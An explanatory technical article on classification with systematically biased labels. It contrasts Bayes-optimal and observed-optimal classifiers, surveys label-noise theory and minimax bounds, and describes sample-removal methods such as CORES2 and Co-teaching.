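# Learning from systematically biased labels: what sample-removal methods do when the Bayes-optimal classifier and the clean labels differ

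## What are biased labels, and what is the Bayes-optimal classifier?

Classification means sorting inputs, such as photographs or job applications, into a fixed set of categories. In supervised learning, a program learns to do this from labeled examples. The labels usually come from people, and some are wrong. A program that sees enough examples can largely average out random errors. But when labels tend to be wrong in the same way on the same kind of input, which researchers call label bias, more data only makes the program better at reproducing the errors.

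One common remedy is sample removal, in which the training method looks for examples whose labels seem wrong and drops either the whole example or just its label. The mathematical guarantees for these methods usually require that every input has one certain right answer and that, for every input, the right label is more common than any single wrong label. Both assumptions are doubtful when the labels record human judgement.

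### A biased CV screener

Suppose a company trains a model to screen CVs on several years of decisions by one human screener, who judges most applicants accurately but wrongly rejects some good candidates from one group. Blum and Stangl (2019) model this situation mathematically in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group B. The screener labels everyone in group A correctly. In group B, each candidate who deserves a positive label gets a negative one with probability v, and every candidate who deserves a negative label gets one.

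The model is simple, but there is good evidence that people behave somewhat like this. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. Names suggesting a Black applicant drew significantly fewer callbacks than names suggesting a White one.

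The clean label of an application is the truth about the candidate, in this case whether they would do the job well. The observed label is what the screener wrote down. An example is corrupted when the two labels differ. The company has only observed labels, and it often could not get clean ones because, as Isley and colleagues point out, success in a job is a vague concept and employers typically see it only in the people they hired.

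### The best possible rule, and the rule that training finds

A CV does not fully determine how someone will perform, so among 100 applicants whose CVs give the model the same input x, perhaps 70 would do well and 30 would not. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that remains when the input is fully known. The true class probability, p(x), is the chance that the clean label is positive given x, which is 0.7 here. The observed class probability, q(x), is the chance that the observed label is positive given x.

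The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each input its most probable clean label, called the Bayes-optimal label. With two labels, it accepts when p(x) is above one half and rejects when p(x) is below. No rule that uses only x makes fewer errors on average against clean labels. For the hundred lookalike applicants, accepting all of them is wrong 30 times, rejecting all of them is wrong 70 times, and tossing a fair coin for each is wrong 50 times on average. Choosing the answer with fewer expected errors at every input gives the lowest expected total. The classifier is optimal only for the information in x. If the company adds reference letters to the file, they may distinguish some of the hundred applicants from others and make a better rule possible.

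The observed-optimal classifier does the same with q(x), picking the most probable observed label. Ordinary training approaches this classifier as the amount of data grows, because it uses only the observed labels.

In the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, models reproduced the bias in their labels in this way, but they predicted scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The team took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. Before training, they added points to the men's scores and subtracted points from the women's. The models had no gender field, but gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the numerical summaries of the application texts. By the team's formula, each point of average bonus for men and penalty for women should add about 1.8 points to the difference between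 the predicted scores for male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application. The measured difference broadly matched the formula.

### Flip rates and the three families of label noise

A flip rate is the probability that the labeller records a clean label as a different one. Write v(x) for the rate at which positives become negatives and u(x) for the rate at which negatives become positives. Then

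q(x) = (1 − v(x)) · p(x) + u(x) · (1 − p(x)).

The left-hand product covers good candidates who keep their positive label, and the right-hand product covers weak candidates who are wrongly labeled positive. With more than two categories, the flip rates form a table with one row per clean label and one column per observed label. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) write the same relation as a matrix product in *Label Noise*. For the screener, u is zero, so the observed rate of positives in group B is (1 − v) times the true rate.

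Researchers sort labelling errors by what the flip rate depends on:

- Random label noise has the same flip rate for every input and every class. A clerk's occasional slip of the finger is roughly like this.
- Class-dependent noise has a flip rate that varies with the clean label and nothing else. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) traces it to classes that resemble each other, which crowd workers then confuse.
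- Input-dependent noise has a flip rate that can also vary from one input to the next. Medical images are the standard example, because some scans are much harder to read than others.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) makes the same distinctions and notes that the random and class-dependent models ignore the properties of individual examples. The names are less settled than the definitions. Some writers borrow terms from the study of missing data and call noise "completely at random", "at random" or "not at random". Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, classifies chance errors that depend on the input as "at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses. An earlier taxonomy by Frénay and Verleysen classifies the input-dependent errors as "not at random". It is therefore safer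 to check what the flip rate depends on than to rely on the name.

Systematic label bias means errors that favour particular wrong answers on particular kinds of input. The screener's errors depend on the input, since the flip rate is v for good candidates in group B and zero for everyone else. Input-dependent errors can also be unbiased, since a radiologist who guesses on blurred scans may err equally in both directions. Label bias does not require bad intent. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) model a labeller who means to be accurate but may be biased against certain groups. Label bias can also occur without a labeller, as Isley and colleagues include any stand-in that systematically diverges from the outcome of interest. For example, healthcare spending is a biased stand-in for medical need because White patients on average spend more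 than equally sick Black patients.

A skewed model does not prove that its labels were biased. People often cite Amazon's internal hiring algorithm, which penalised CVs containing terms like "women's", as a case of a model learning from prejudiced decisions. Isley and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have lacked job-relevant information that correlates with gender, and used gender as a substitute. Something similar seems to have happened in their own data. A model trained on the scores with no added bias still favoured the female version of an application by 0.64 points (plus or minus 0.56), and the effect almost disappeared in models with a broader set of features.

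### Two gaps that look alike in the data

An observed "no" on a CV that deserves a "yes" on average can come about in two very different ways.

A clean label can be correct and still differ from the Bayes-optimal label. Of the hundred applicants with the same CV, thirty would do the job badly, so their clean labels are negative, but the Bayes-optimal label for that CV is positive. The labels differ because the CV doesn't determine how well someone would do the job, so they would differ even with a perfect screener. In *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe clean labels as draws from the true class probabilities, whereas the Bayes-optimal label is fixed once the input is. Blum and Stangl note in a footnote that the two are easy to confuse, because their method for generating true labels is mathematically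 the same as adding random noise to the Bayes-optimal label. The flipped labels would usually be read as errors, but Blum and Stangl treat them as the truth and the classifier as only the best guess from the visible features.

The "no" may instead be the screener's error. A few such errors don't change the best rule. If there are enough of them on one kind of CV, "no" becomes the most common observed label for that kind, and the observed-optimal classifier differs from the Bayes-optimal one. The inputs where the two classifiers disagree make up the disagreement region. Zhu and colleagues call it the zero-signal region and expect it to contain at least some inputs in most real problems.

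An example is ambiguous when its clean label differs from the Bayes-optimal label, and corrupted when its observed label differs from the clean one. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which two rules give different labels. With three or more categories, an example's Bayes-optimal, clean and observed labels can all differ, as Yang and colleagues note. For instance, the best prediction for a CV may be "interview" when the candidate in truth merits "waiting list" and the screener wrote "reject".

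### Four cases

The table illustrates the interaction with numbers. Each row describes a set of group B applicants with identical CVs, whose positive labels the screener flips to negative at rate v.

| Case | True rate of positives | v | Observed rate of positives | Share of examples corrupted | Bayes-optimal label | Observed-optimal label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 30% | positive | positive |
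| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0% | positive | positive |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 60% | positive | negative |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 21% | positive | negative |

Cases 1 and 2 produce the same data, 70 positives and 30 negatives in every hundred. In case 1 all 30 negatives are errors, and in case 2 none of them are. A learner cannot determine from the observed labels which case it is in.

In case 3, the bias alone is strong enough to make the majority observed label wrong. Every candidate is good, but the screener rejects most of them.

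In case 4, ambiguity and bias together lower the observed rate of positive labels to 0.49, although bias alone (case 1) or ambiguity alone (case 2) would leave it at 0.70. Of a hundred applicants, 49 are good and labeled positive, 21 are good but labeled negative, and 30 are weak and correctly labeled negative. Negative labels are now a slight majority, so the rule that best fits them rejects all hundred applicants. That rule is wrong about 70 of them, while a rule that accepts them all is wrong about 30. The amount of corruption is a poor guide to the harm, since case 4 has fewer corrupted examples than case 1, where the errors don't change the best rule.

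More generally, the two classifiers disagree about a group B applicant whenever p is above one half and (1 − v)p is below it. With v at 0.3, the observed-optimal classifier accepts group B applicants only if their true probability is above about 0.71, while the threshold for group A is 0.5. It still accepts the strongest group B applicants but rejects good ones whose outcomes are less certain. In Blum and Stangl's model, every group B applicant on the favourable side of the Bayes-optimal rule has the same true probability. Once negative labels outnumber positive ones among these applicants, the best rule on the biased data rejects all of group B.

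*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the two flip rates to add up to less than one at every input, a common technical condition that keeps the observed label informative about the clean one. All four cases meet this condition. It ensures that q rises when p rises, but the majority label can still be wrong.

### Where the question comes from

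*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) introduced CORES2, a "sample sieve" that discards examples whose labels fit the model's current predictions too poorly. The paper proves that, with enough data, a model of unlimited capacity and a suitable setting of one parameter, the sieve separates clean examples from corrupted ones perfectly, even when the noise depends on the input.

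The proof assumes that clean labels are Bayes-optimal, which rules out ambiguity, and that at every input the labeller is more likely to record the correct label than any particular wrong one. Under these assumptions, the disagreement region is empty. If the true label is certain, the observed class probabilities are the rates at which the labeller records each class when that label is true, and the correct label has the highest rate. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) state this result in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* and observe that most earlier theory assumed the true label is certain. Without that assumption, the region can be non-empty.

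Only case 1 satisfies both assumptions. Case 3 violates the assumption about the labeller, and cases 2 and 4 violate the assumption about certainty. An audit is most likely to miss case 4, because a screener who correctly labels 70% of good candidates and all weak ones looks accurate enough.

Cheng and colleagues defend the certainty assumption by pointing to popular image datasets such as CIFAR, a collection of small photographs that each belong to one well-defined class. They add that the assumption could technically be relaxed and that they adopt it to keep the presentation clean. Their defence seems fair for photographs of frogs and ships, but it is less clear for finer categories. Feng and colleagues argue that the 100-class version of CIFAR carries more inherent uncertainty than the 10-class version because its classes are finer, though they do not measure the uncertainty directly.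 For CVs the defence is weak. The CORES2 paper closes by naming the case where Bayes-optimal and clean labels differ as future work.

Some of the same researchers soon changed the target from the clean label to the Bayes-optimal label. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, did so because predicting the Bayes-optimal label gives the best accuracy on clean test data. Yang and colleagues also target it, partly because the observed data can sometimes determine an input's Bayes-optimal label even when the clean labels of individual examples can't be recovered. They use a test from earlier work, under which a label is Bayes-optimal if no flip rate exceeds a known bound r and the label's observed probability is above (1 + r)/2.

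When r is 0.3, the threshold is 0.65. The observed positive rate in cases 1 and 2 is 0.70, which is above the threshold, so "positive" is the right label for those CVs, even though nobody can tell which of the 30 negatives are mistakes. In case 4, with 49 positives and 51 negatives, the rates of both labels are well below the threshold, so the test is inconclusive.

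## When do wrong labels leave the best classifier unchanged, and what is lost when they do not?

As cases 1 and 4 showed, the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly which patterns are harmless.

### Random errors

Suppose a clerk flips each yes-or-no label with probability f, regardless of the input and of the correct answer. Take any classifier and call its error rate against clean labels R. The classifier disagrees with an observed label if it is wrong and the clerk left the label alone, which has probability (1 − f)R, or if it is right and the clerk flipped the label, which has probability f(1 − R). Adding these gives

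observed disagreement = f + (1 − 2f) · R.

When f is below one half, disagreement with the observed labels rises with R, so the classifier with the fewest real errors also disagrees least with those labels. With f at 0.3, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 15% disagree with 32% and 36% of the observed labels. Diochnos, who credits the result to Angluin and Laird, notes that it holds even if none of the available classifiers is perfect. Plain training minimizes disagreement with the observed labels, so it still finds the best available classifier if there is enough data.

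The noise does make the search more expensive. It shrinks the gap between the two classifiers from 10 percentage points to 4, and smaller gaps take more examples to measure. Suppose there are N candidate classifiers, one of them perfect. To find one with an error rate below α, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2 · ln(2N/δ) / (α² · (1 − 2f)²)

examples. The factor 1/(1 − 2f)² is about 6 when f is 0.3, but 100 when f is 0.45 and 2,500 when f is 0.49.

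The same formula can be used to estimate f. A perfect classifier has R = 0 and disagrees with a share f of the observed labels, so the lowest disagreement in a large sample is close to the flip rate. This only works when clean labels are certain. In case 2, the labels are ambiguous and the lowest possible disagreement is 30%, so the estimate would be 30% even though nobody made an error and the true flip rate is zero.

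### Tipping points

With more than two categories, plain training can survive far more noise. Suppose there are K classes, a share f of the labels is wrong, and the wrong labels spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. If p_k is the true probability of class k at some input, its observed probability is

q_k = (1 − f) · p_k + f/(K − 1) · (1 − p_k) = [1 − f · K/(K − 1)] · p_k + f/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every class, so the classes keep their order as long as the square bracket is positive, which is when f is below (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. With ten classes and 80% of labels wrong, an input whose correct label is certain still gets that label 20% of the time and each wrong one only about 9% of the time. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the threshold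 is 99.9% for ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 categories.

Experiments match this closely. Zhu and colleagues trained a small neural network on the handwritten digits in MNIST after corrupting the labels uniformly. Average accuracy on clean test labels was 99.0% with no noise, 96.6% with 70% of the training labels wrong, 84.9% with 85% wrong and 9.1% with 90% wrong. The decline just before the tipping point would be expected with a finite sample, since the correct label is then only slightly more common than each wrong one. With two classes, the accuracy of a simple classifier on artificial data fell from 89% at 40% noise to 20% at 55%, because it was now learning the opposite of the true labels.

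Real errors rarely spread so evenly. Someone who mislabels a photograph of a truck is more likely to call it a car than a frog. Oyen and colleagues describe class-dependent noise by its spread s, the number of wrong classes that each class's errors go to. An input whose correct label is certain gets that label with probability 1 − f and each of the s wrong ones with probability f/s, so the correct label remains the most likely while f is below s/(s + 1). If all the errors in a class go to one other class, s is 1 and the limit is 50%, however many classes there are.

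In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network's accuracy with a spread of one fell from 59% at 40% noise to 35% at 60% noise. Accuracy with CleanLab, a tool that removes examples it flags as corrupted, fell from 83% to 22%. Cleaning helped a lot when most labels were correct and did harm when most were wrong. When the errors were spread over five classes, CleanLab still reached 82% at 60% noise.

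The 50% figure applies only when the true label is certain or nearly so. Suppose labellers mistake class A for B, B for C and C for A, each 20% of the time. An input with true probabilities of 0.50 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.05 for C then has observed probabilities of 0.41, 0.46 and 0.13. B has replaced A as the most probable class, although only 20% of the labels are wrong.

Zhu and colleagues prove exact conditions under which wrong labels leave the best classifier unchanged. When each input's correct label is certain, the CORES2 assumption that the correct label is more likely to be observed than any particular wrong one is both necessary and sufficient. When the true probabilities can take any values, that assumption is no longer sufficient. The errors at each input must also be spread evenly over all the wrong classes, with the same total error rate for every class, though this rate may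 differ between inputs. Otherwise, when two classes are almost tied, errors that add more to one than to the other can change which is more likely.

### Errors that depend on the input

With two categories, an even spread just means that positives and negatives flip at the same rate. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study this case in detail. They let the flip rate f(x) vary in any way between inputs, provided that it stays below one half everywhere. Putting u = v = f into the earlier formula for q gives

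q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (p(x) − ½).

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so p and q are on the same side of one half. The radiologist who guesses on blurred scans satisfies the condition if their labels are slightly better than chance on even the worst scans. Under this condition, any method that approaches the best classifier for the observed labels also approaches the best one for the clean labels. Menon and colleagues also show that a classifier's excess error, meaning its error rate minus that of the best classifier, is at most 1/(1 − 2f_max) times as large on clean labels as on observed ones, where f_max is the highest flip rate. If that rate is 0.45, the factor is ten.

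These guarantees assume a classifier flexible enough to treat each kind of input separately. Minimising errors on the observed labels is equivalent to minimising true errors with each input weighted by 1 − 2f(x), so inputs with noisier labels count for less. The weights make no difference to a flexible classifier, which can give every input its best answer. A classifier limited to a straight line often has to get some inputs wrong to get others right, and the weights can change which line is best. They do no harm if some line makes no errors on the clean labels.

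One half is the only threshold that label flips leave unchanged. For a general threshold t, p(x) is above t exactly when q(x) is above t + f(x)(1 − 2t). A hospital that wants to scan every patient whose chance of having a disease is above 10% would have to scan those with an observed rate above 14% where the flip rate is 0.05, but only those above 26% where it is 0.2. It would therefore need to know the flip rate for each kind of patient.

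Noise can also change the order in which a model ranks patients. A patient with a 90% chance of disease and a 40% chance of a flipped label will be labeled positive 58% of the time, and so will rank below a patient with a 70% chance of disease and no label errors. Menon and colleagues prove that noise preserves the order if errors are most common on the most ambiguous inputs and become rarer as the answer becomes clearer, with a further condition on the difference between the flip rates for positives and negatives. This seems a reasonable description of careful annotators, and it allows some bias because the two rates can differ.

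The CV screener from the previous section satisfies these conditions within group B. With v at 0.3, q is 0.7 times p, so stronger candidates still have higher observed rates. This order does not always hold between groups. A group B applicant with a true probability of 0.8 has an observed rate of 0.56 and ranks below a group A applicant with a true probability of 0.6.

Menon and colleagues took the sixes and sevens from MNIST, removed the digits that a straight-line rule could not separate clearly, and flipped labels mostly near the boundary between the two classes. A plain least-squares classifier was still 94% accurate with 30% of the labels flipped. With 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, even though no digit's label had more than a 50% chance of being flipped. An algorithm that uses the order that survives the noise reached 81%.

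### Concentrated errors

The condition has to hold at every input, so a low average error rate does not guarantee that the best classifier is unchanged. Suppose each input has only one correct label and 10% of the observed labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly across inputs, the best classifier stays the same. But if they all fall on just under a fifth of the inputs, with slightly more than half of the labels there flipped, the observed-optimal classifier is wrong on nearly 20% of inputs.

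Oyen and colleagues work out where a given number of label errors does the most damage. Errors near an existing boundary between classes matter little, because the inputs there are ambiguous and either label is almost equally good. The most damaging errors replace the correct label with the second most likely one on inputs far from any boundary, where the correct class is much more likely than any other. Enough of these errors in one place create a false boundary. On artificial data with up to ten classes, they significantly reduced a small network's accuracy when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong, far below the tipping points for uniform and class-dependent noise.

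The effect on photographs was smaller. With 20% of labels wrong and a spread of one, an ordinary network scored 54% on CIFAR-100 under input-dependent errors and 57% under class-dependent errors. On CIFAR-10 the difference was about one point. The team didn't have true class probabilities for the photographs and chose which labels to flip by visual similarity, so these errors were probably not close to the worst possible.

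### Labellers who choose their errors

Theorists also study what happens when an adversary controls the errors. Diochnos defines two such models for two categories and certain clean labels.

Under Massart noise, each input has its own flip rate, up to a cap below one half. This is the condition of Menon and colleagues without the ambiguity, so the best classifier is unchanged.

Under malicious classification noise, an adversary gets the opportunity to change each example's label independently with the same probability f, which is below one half. The adversary may then flip the label or leave it, and may base the choice on all earlier examples. Diochnos finds that plain training needs no more data under this noise than under random noise. The adversary cannot choose when the opportunities come, so it cannot concentrate them on one kind of input.

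That protection depends on the labels being certain. When f is 0.3, an adversary that flips as many positive labels as it can and no negative ones does the same damage as the screener in case 4. A labeller who makes all their errors in one direction has the same effect, even without malice.

The protection also fails if the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. Diochnos classifies this as poisoning rather than noise. Even a modest number of chosen corruptions can make plain training produce a very bad classifier.

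An adversary who can change the inputs as well as the labels is even more dangerous. No method can guarantee an error rate below α if the adversary can change a share α/(1 + α) or more of the examples. For a target of 5%, that share is 4.8%. The proof, which goes back to Kearns and Li, uses two rules that differ only on one rare input. The adversary keeps inserting that input with the wrong label until it appears equally often with each label. The data are then the same whichever rule is true, so any method must fail for one of them.

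### Three explanations for the same data

The same argument applies when only the labels are wrong. If 40% of the applicants with a particular CV have a positive observed label, at least three explanations are consistent with that rate.

| Explanation | True rate of positives | The labeller's errors | Observed rate of positives | Best answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh labeller | 1.0 | flips 60% of positives | 0.40 | positive |
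| Lenient labeller | 0 | flips 40% of negatives | 0.40 | negative |
| Ambiguous CV | 0.4 | none | 0.40 | negative |

If each applicant has only one label, no method can tell these explanations apart. More data would measure the 0.40 more precisely, but all three predict exactly that figure. Nor does it help by itself to look at similar CVs, because the labeller may make the same errors on them. Menon and colleagues rearrange the formula for q to recover the true probability:

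p(x) = (q(x) − u(x)) / (1 − v(x) − u(x)).

The observed labels provide q, but u and v must come from another source. Oyen and colleagues likewise note that label noise is not generally distinguishable from overlap between classes.

Rejecting all the applicants is wrong every time if the labeller was harsh, wrong 40% of the time if the CV is ambiguous, and never wrong if the labeller was lenient. Any method that gives an answer must rely on an assumption. CORES2, for example, assumes that each CV has only one correct label, which rules out the ambiguous CV, and that labellers are right more often than wrong, which rules out the harsh labeller. That leaves only the lenient labeller, so the method would remove the positive labels, 40% of the total, as errors. This would be correct if the labeller was lenient, but would throw away correct labels under the other two explanations.

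Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, turn this kind of argument into a bound for two categories, where ρ caps the sum of the two flip rates at any input. Their proof uses three inputs. One is always positive, one is always negative, and the third has two possible cases. In the first case, it is positive with probability 1/(2 − ρ) and the labeller flips a share ρ/2 of its positives. In the second, it is positive with probability (1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ) and the labeller flips a share ρ/2 of its negatives. Half of its observed labels are positive in both cases. If ρ is 0.6, either 71% of its clean labels are positive and the labeller flips 30% of those, or 29% are positive and the labeller flips 30% of the negatives.

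Any method therefore has an excess error of at least ρ/16 on some problem, no matter how much data it has. Inputs whose labels are certain don't help, because the flip rates at one input carry no information about the rates at another. If the flip rates depended only on the class, these inputs would reveal them.

Im and Grigas also prove that the error of plain training exceeds that of the best classifier in the family it searches by at most 3ρ plus a term that shrinks with more data. They conclude that plain training is optimal, since this bound and the lower bound are both proportional to ρ. However, the bounds differ by a factor of 48, and 3ρ exceeds 100% once ρ is above one third. A bigger weakness is that ρ includes harmless errors. The clerk who flips 30% of labels at random has a ρ of 0.6 but does no lasting damage.

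### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues get a sharper result by measuring, input by input, how much the observed labels still reveal about the best answer. They call this the relative signal strength. With two categories it is

M(x) = max{ (q(x) − ½) / (p(x) − ½), 0 }.

In case 1, p is 1.0 and q is 0.70, so the strength is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In case 2 there are no errors, so the strength is 1. In cases 3 and 4 the observed majority is wrong, so the fraction is negative and the strength is zero. At p = ½ the strength is infinite by convention, because both answers are equally good and choosing either one loses nothing.

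For more categories, the strength is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

(highest q − q_j) / (highest p − p_j).

If an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes and the observed probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. The strength depends only on how far ahead the leading class is, so errors can change the probabilities a lot without reducing it much, if they leave the right class well ahead.

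Several earlier results concern relative signal strength. Menon and colleagues' formula gives a strength of 1 − 2f(x) when positives and negatives flip at the same rate. This is the factor by which random noise shrinks the gaps between classifiers. The strength is zero in the disagreement region and positive everywhere else, except at inputs with exact ties.

### How much is lost

Suppose that the strength is above some value κ for at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs, so that ε is the largest possible share with a weak signal. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any method that uses n observed labels, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected excess error is at least

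(1 − 1/K) · ε + constant / (κ · √n).

The second term vanishes as n grows, but the first is a permanent loss. With a weak-signal share of 10%, this loss can be 5 percentage points with two classes and 9 with ten.

The first term comes from a construction similar to the three explanations above. A single input has probability ε, and its observed label is always class 1, but its clean label is one of the K classes, chosen at random. The observed labels contain no information about that choice, so every method gets the input wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The second term comes from the other inputs, where the task is the usual one of estimating the most probable class from a finite sample, made harder by the weaker signal. Halving κ quadruples the data needed to reach the same accuracy.

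They then prove that plain training almost reaches this limit. Its expected excess error is at most

ε + (1/κ) · √(V/n),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The proof splits the inputs into two parts. Where the signal is weak, it simply assumes that the classifier gets everything wrong, which costs at most ε. Where the signal is strong, the excess error on clean labels is at most 1/κ times the excess error on observed labels, and plain training reduces the latter as data accumulate. The small difference between ε and (1 − 1/K)ε arises because a method that knew where the signal was weak could guess at random there.

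The result assumes that the family contains the observed-optimal classifier and that training finds the member with the fewest disagreements. Its constants are too large to predict accuracy. With two classes, V = 10, κ = 0.4 and a million examples, the full formula allows about 35 percentage points of excess error on top of ε. The result is still useful for showing which part of the loss more data can remove.

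The permanent loss on a particular problem may be much lower than ε. Inputs with a weak but positive signal can eventually be learned, so only the disagreement region causes permanent loss, and the amount depends on how ambiguous the inputs there are. If a tenth of all applicants are like those in case 4, the observed-optimal classifier loses 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 4 percentage points of accuracy. If they are like those in case 3, who are all good, it loses 10 points.

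### What a minimax bound rules out

Results of this type are called minimax bounds. They compare methods by their performance on the problem where each does worst. The lower bound means that no method that learns from observed labels alone can beat the limit on every problem in the class.

The bound does not rule out a method that does better on the particular problem someone has. Suppose a method predicts "positive" when the observed rate is 0.40, on the assumption that the labeller was harsh. It will be right about every applicant if the labeller was harsh and wrong about every applicant if the labeller was lenient. A company that knows its screener is harsh should use such a method. The bound doesn't apply to that company, because the company can exclude the problems on which the method fails.

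Plain training is near-optimal in the same limited sense. No method has a much better worst case, but some may well do better on typical data. Any improvement from sample removal inside the disagreement region therefore has to come from an assumption about the errors. If the assumption is false, the same removals can make the classifier worse.

### Ignoring the noise in practice

Large neural networks trained on noisy labels without precautions often do badly, because they are flexible enough to memorise the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore first turn each image into numerical features with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They then fit logistic regression, a simple classifier, to the features and the noisy labels, making no adjustment for the noise.

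They tested this on CIFAR-N, the CIFAR photographs with labels from human annotators. The method was 95.7% accurate on clean test labels after training on the noisiest ten-class labels, 40% of which are wrong. On the 100-class version it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for ProMix, the strongest specialised method in the comparison. In 2024 it beat the leading entries on the public leaderboard for five of the six sets of labels, but ProMix did better on the noisiest ten-class set, with 96.3%.

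The classifier probably does so well with 40% of its labels wrong because the errors seldom outnumber the correct labels on any one kind of image. The team estimated the clean and noisy class probabilities by fitting a classifier to each set of labels, and put the disagreement region at no more than 4% of images. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, because it depends on how good the two fitted models are. But it agrees well with the accuracy figures, since the same procedure scores 99.3% with clean labels, 3.5 points higher.

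Much of the lead over other methods seems to come from the features. With features from a network trained only on unlabeled CIFAR images, the same procedure scored 87.8% on the noisiest ten-class labels and 58.0% on the 100-class ones, both lower than all four specialised methods in the comparison. So the experiment supports using good features more than it supports ignoring noise in general.

Keeping the classifier simple also helped when labels were noisy. With a smaller version of DINOv2, fine-tuning the whole network after fitting the simple classifier raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean labels but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the noisiest labels. Methods designed for noisy labels could still improve on the standard training loss. On the full DINOv2 features, a loss less sensitive to wrong labels raised accuracy with the noisiest labels from 95.7% to 96.7%, slightly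 above ProMix.

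## How do methods that remove corrupted samples decide what to remove?

Sample-removal methods have no access to the clean labels, so they must detect corruption from the inputs and the observed labels. Most use the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For a single example, the usual loss is −ln g, where g is the probability that the network currently assigns to the example's observed label. The loss is 0 if g is 1, 0.69 if g is 0.5 and 4.6 if g is 0.01. A high loss means the label conflicts with what the network has learned so far, possibly because the label is wrong.

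### Early fitting and memorisation

The loss is informative because networks fit some examples faster than others. In the first few epochs, or passes through the data, they learn patterns that many examples share. They memorise the exceptions later, and a large network will eventually memorise nearly all of them. A mislabelled example is usually an exception, so its loss tends to stay high for a while after the losses of most clean examples have fallen.

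*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that this happens in a simplified setting. Each input combines a fixed pattern, whose sign gives the clean label, with random values unique to that example. The labeller flips positive and negative labels at constant rates below one half, and a small two-layer network learns from the resulting labels.

At first, clean examples pull the network towards the shared pattern and corrupted examples pull it away. The network learns the pattern because there are more clean examples. By the end of this stage, it predicts the clean label of every training example, including the corrupted ones. A loss cut-off at ln 2, which corresponds to a probability of one half, then separates the two groups perfectly, with clean examples below it and corrupted examples above.

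After that, the network can reduce its loss much further only by using the random values to recognise individual corrupted examples. It eventually memorises a constant fraction of the wrong labels. Its error rate is then at least half the smaller flip rate on test inputs that contain noisy copies of the random values from the training set.

In a simulation with 100 examples and a flip rate of 10%, the share of wrong labels that the network's predictions matched fell to zero and then rose. A standard image network showed the same pattern on photographs of aeroplanes and cars with a flip rate of 20%, and by the end its predictions matched all the wrong labels.

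The theorem only covers errors that do not depend on the input. Its proof needs clean labels to outnumber wrong ones on the shared pattern, so it gives no reason to expect a high loss when many similar inputs have the same wrong label. It also doesn't show how to calculate when the early stage ends. The paper suggests using the point where accuracy on held-out data peaks.

In larger networks the separation is far from perfect, even with random errors. In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) ranked 45,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs by loss after corrupting 40% of the labels at random, which left 27,000 clean. Labels were clean for 92.7% of the 10,000 photographs with the lowest losses, but for only 82.9% of the lowest 25,000. They attribute this to clean but difficult examples, which also have high losses. When they instead ranked examples by how soon the network predicted the observed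 label for several epochs in a row, 93.6% of the first 25,000 labels were clean.

### Small losses, clusters and class thresholds

The simplest way to use the loss is to train only on the examples where it is lowest. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, do this with two networks that start from different random values. For each small batch of data:

1. Each network calculates its loss on every example in the batch.
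2. Each network selects the examples with the smallest losses.
3. Each network updates itself on the examples that the other one selected.

The share of samples that each network drops starts near zero and grows over the first ten epochs until it equals the share of wrong labels in the data. If that share is 30%, the networks drop about 3% of each batch after the first epoch, 6% after the second, and 30% from the tenth epoch on. This schedule keeps nearly all the data at first, while the networks are learning the common patterns, and drops the samples with suspicious labels before the networks memorise them.

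The two networks exchange the examples they select because a single network would train on its own mistakes. If it wrongly selected a corrupted example, it would fit that example better and be more likely to select it again. Two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

In its original tests on MNIST, Co-teaching was more accurate than plain training. With 45% of each digit's labels changed to one particular other digit, it reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for plain training. With 20% of labels changed at random, it reached 97.3%, compared with 94.1%.

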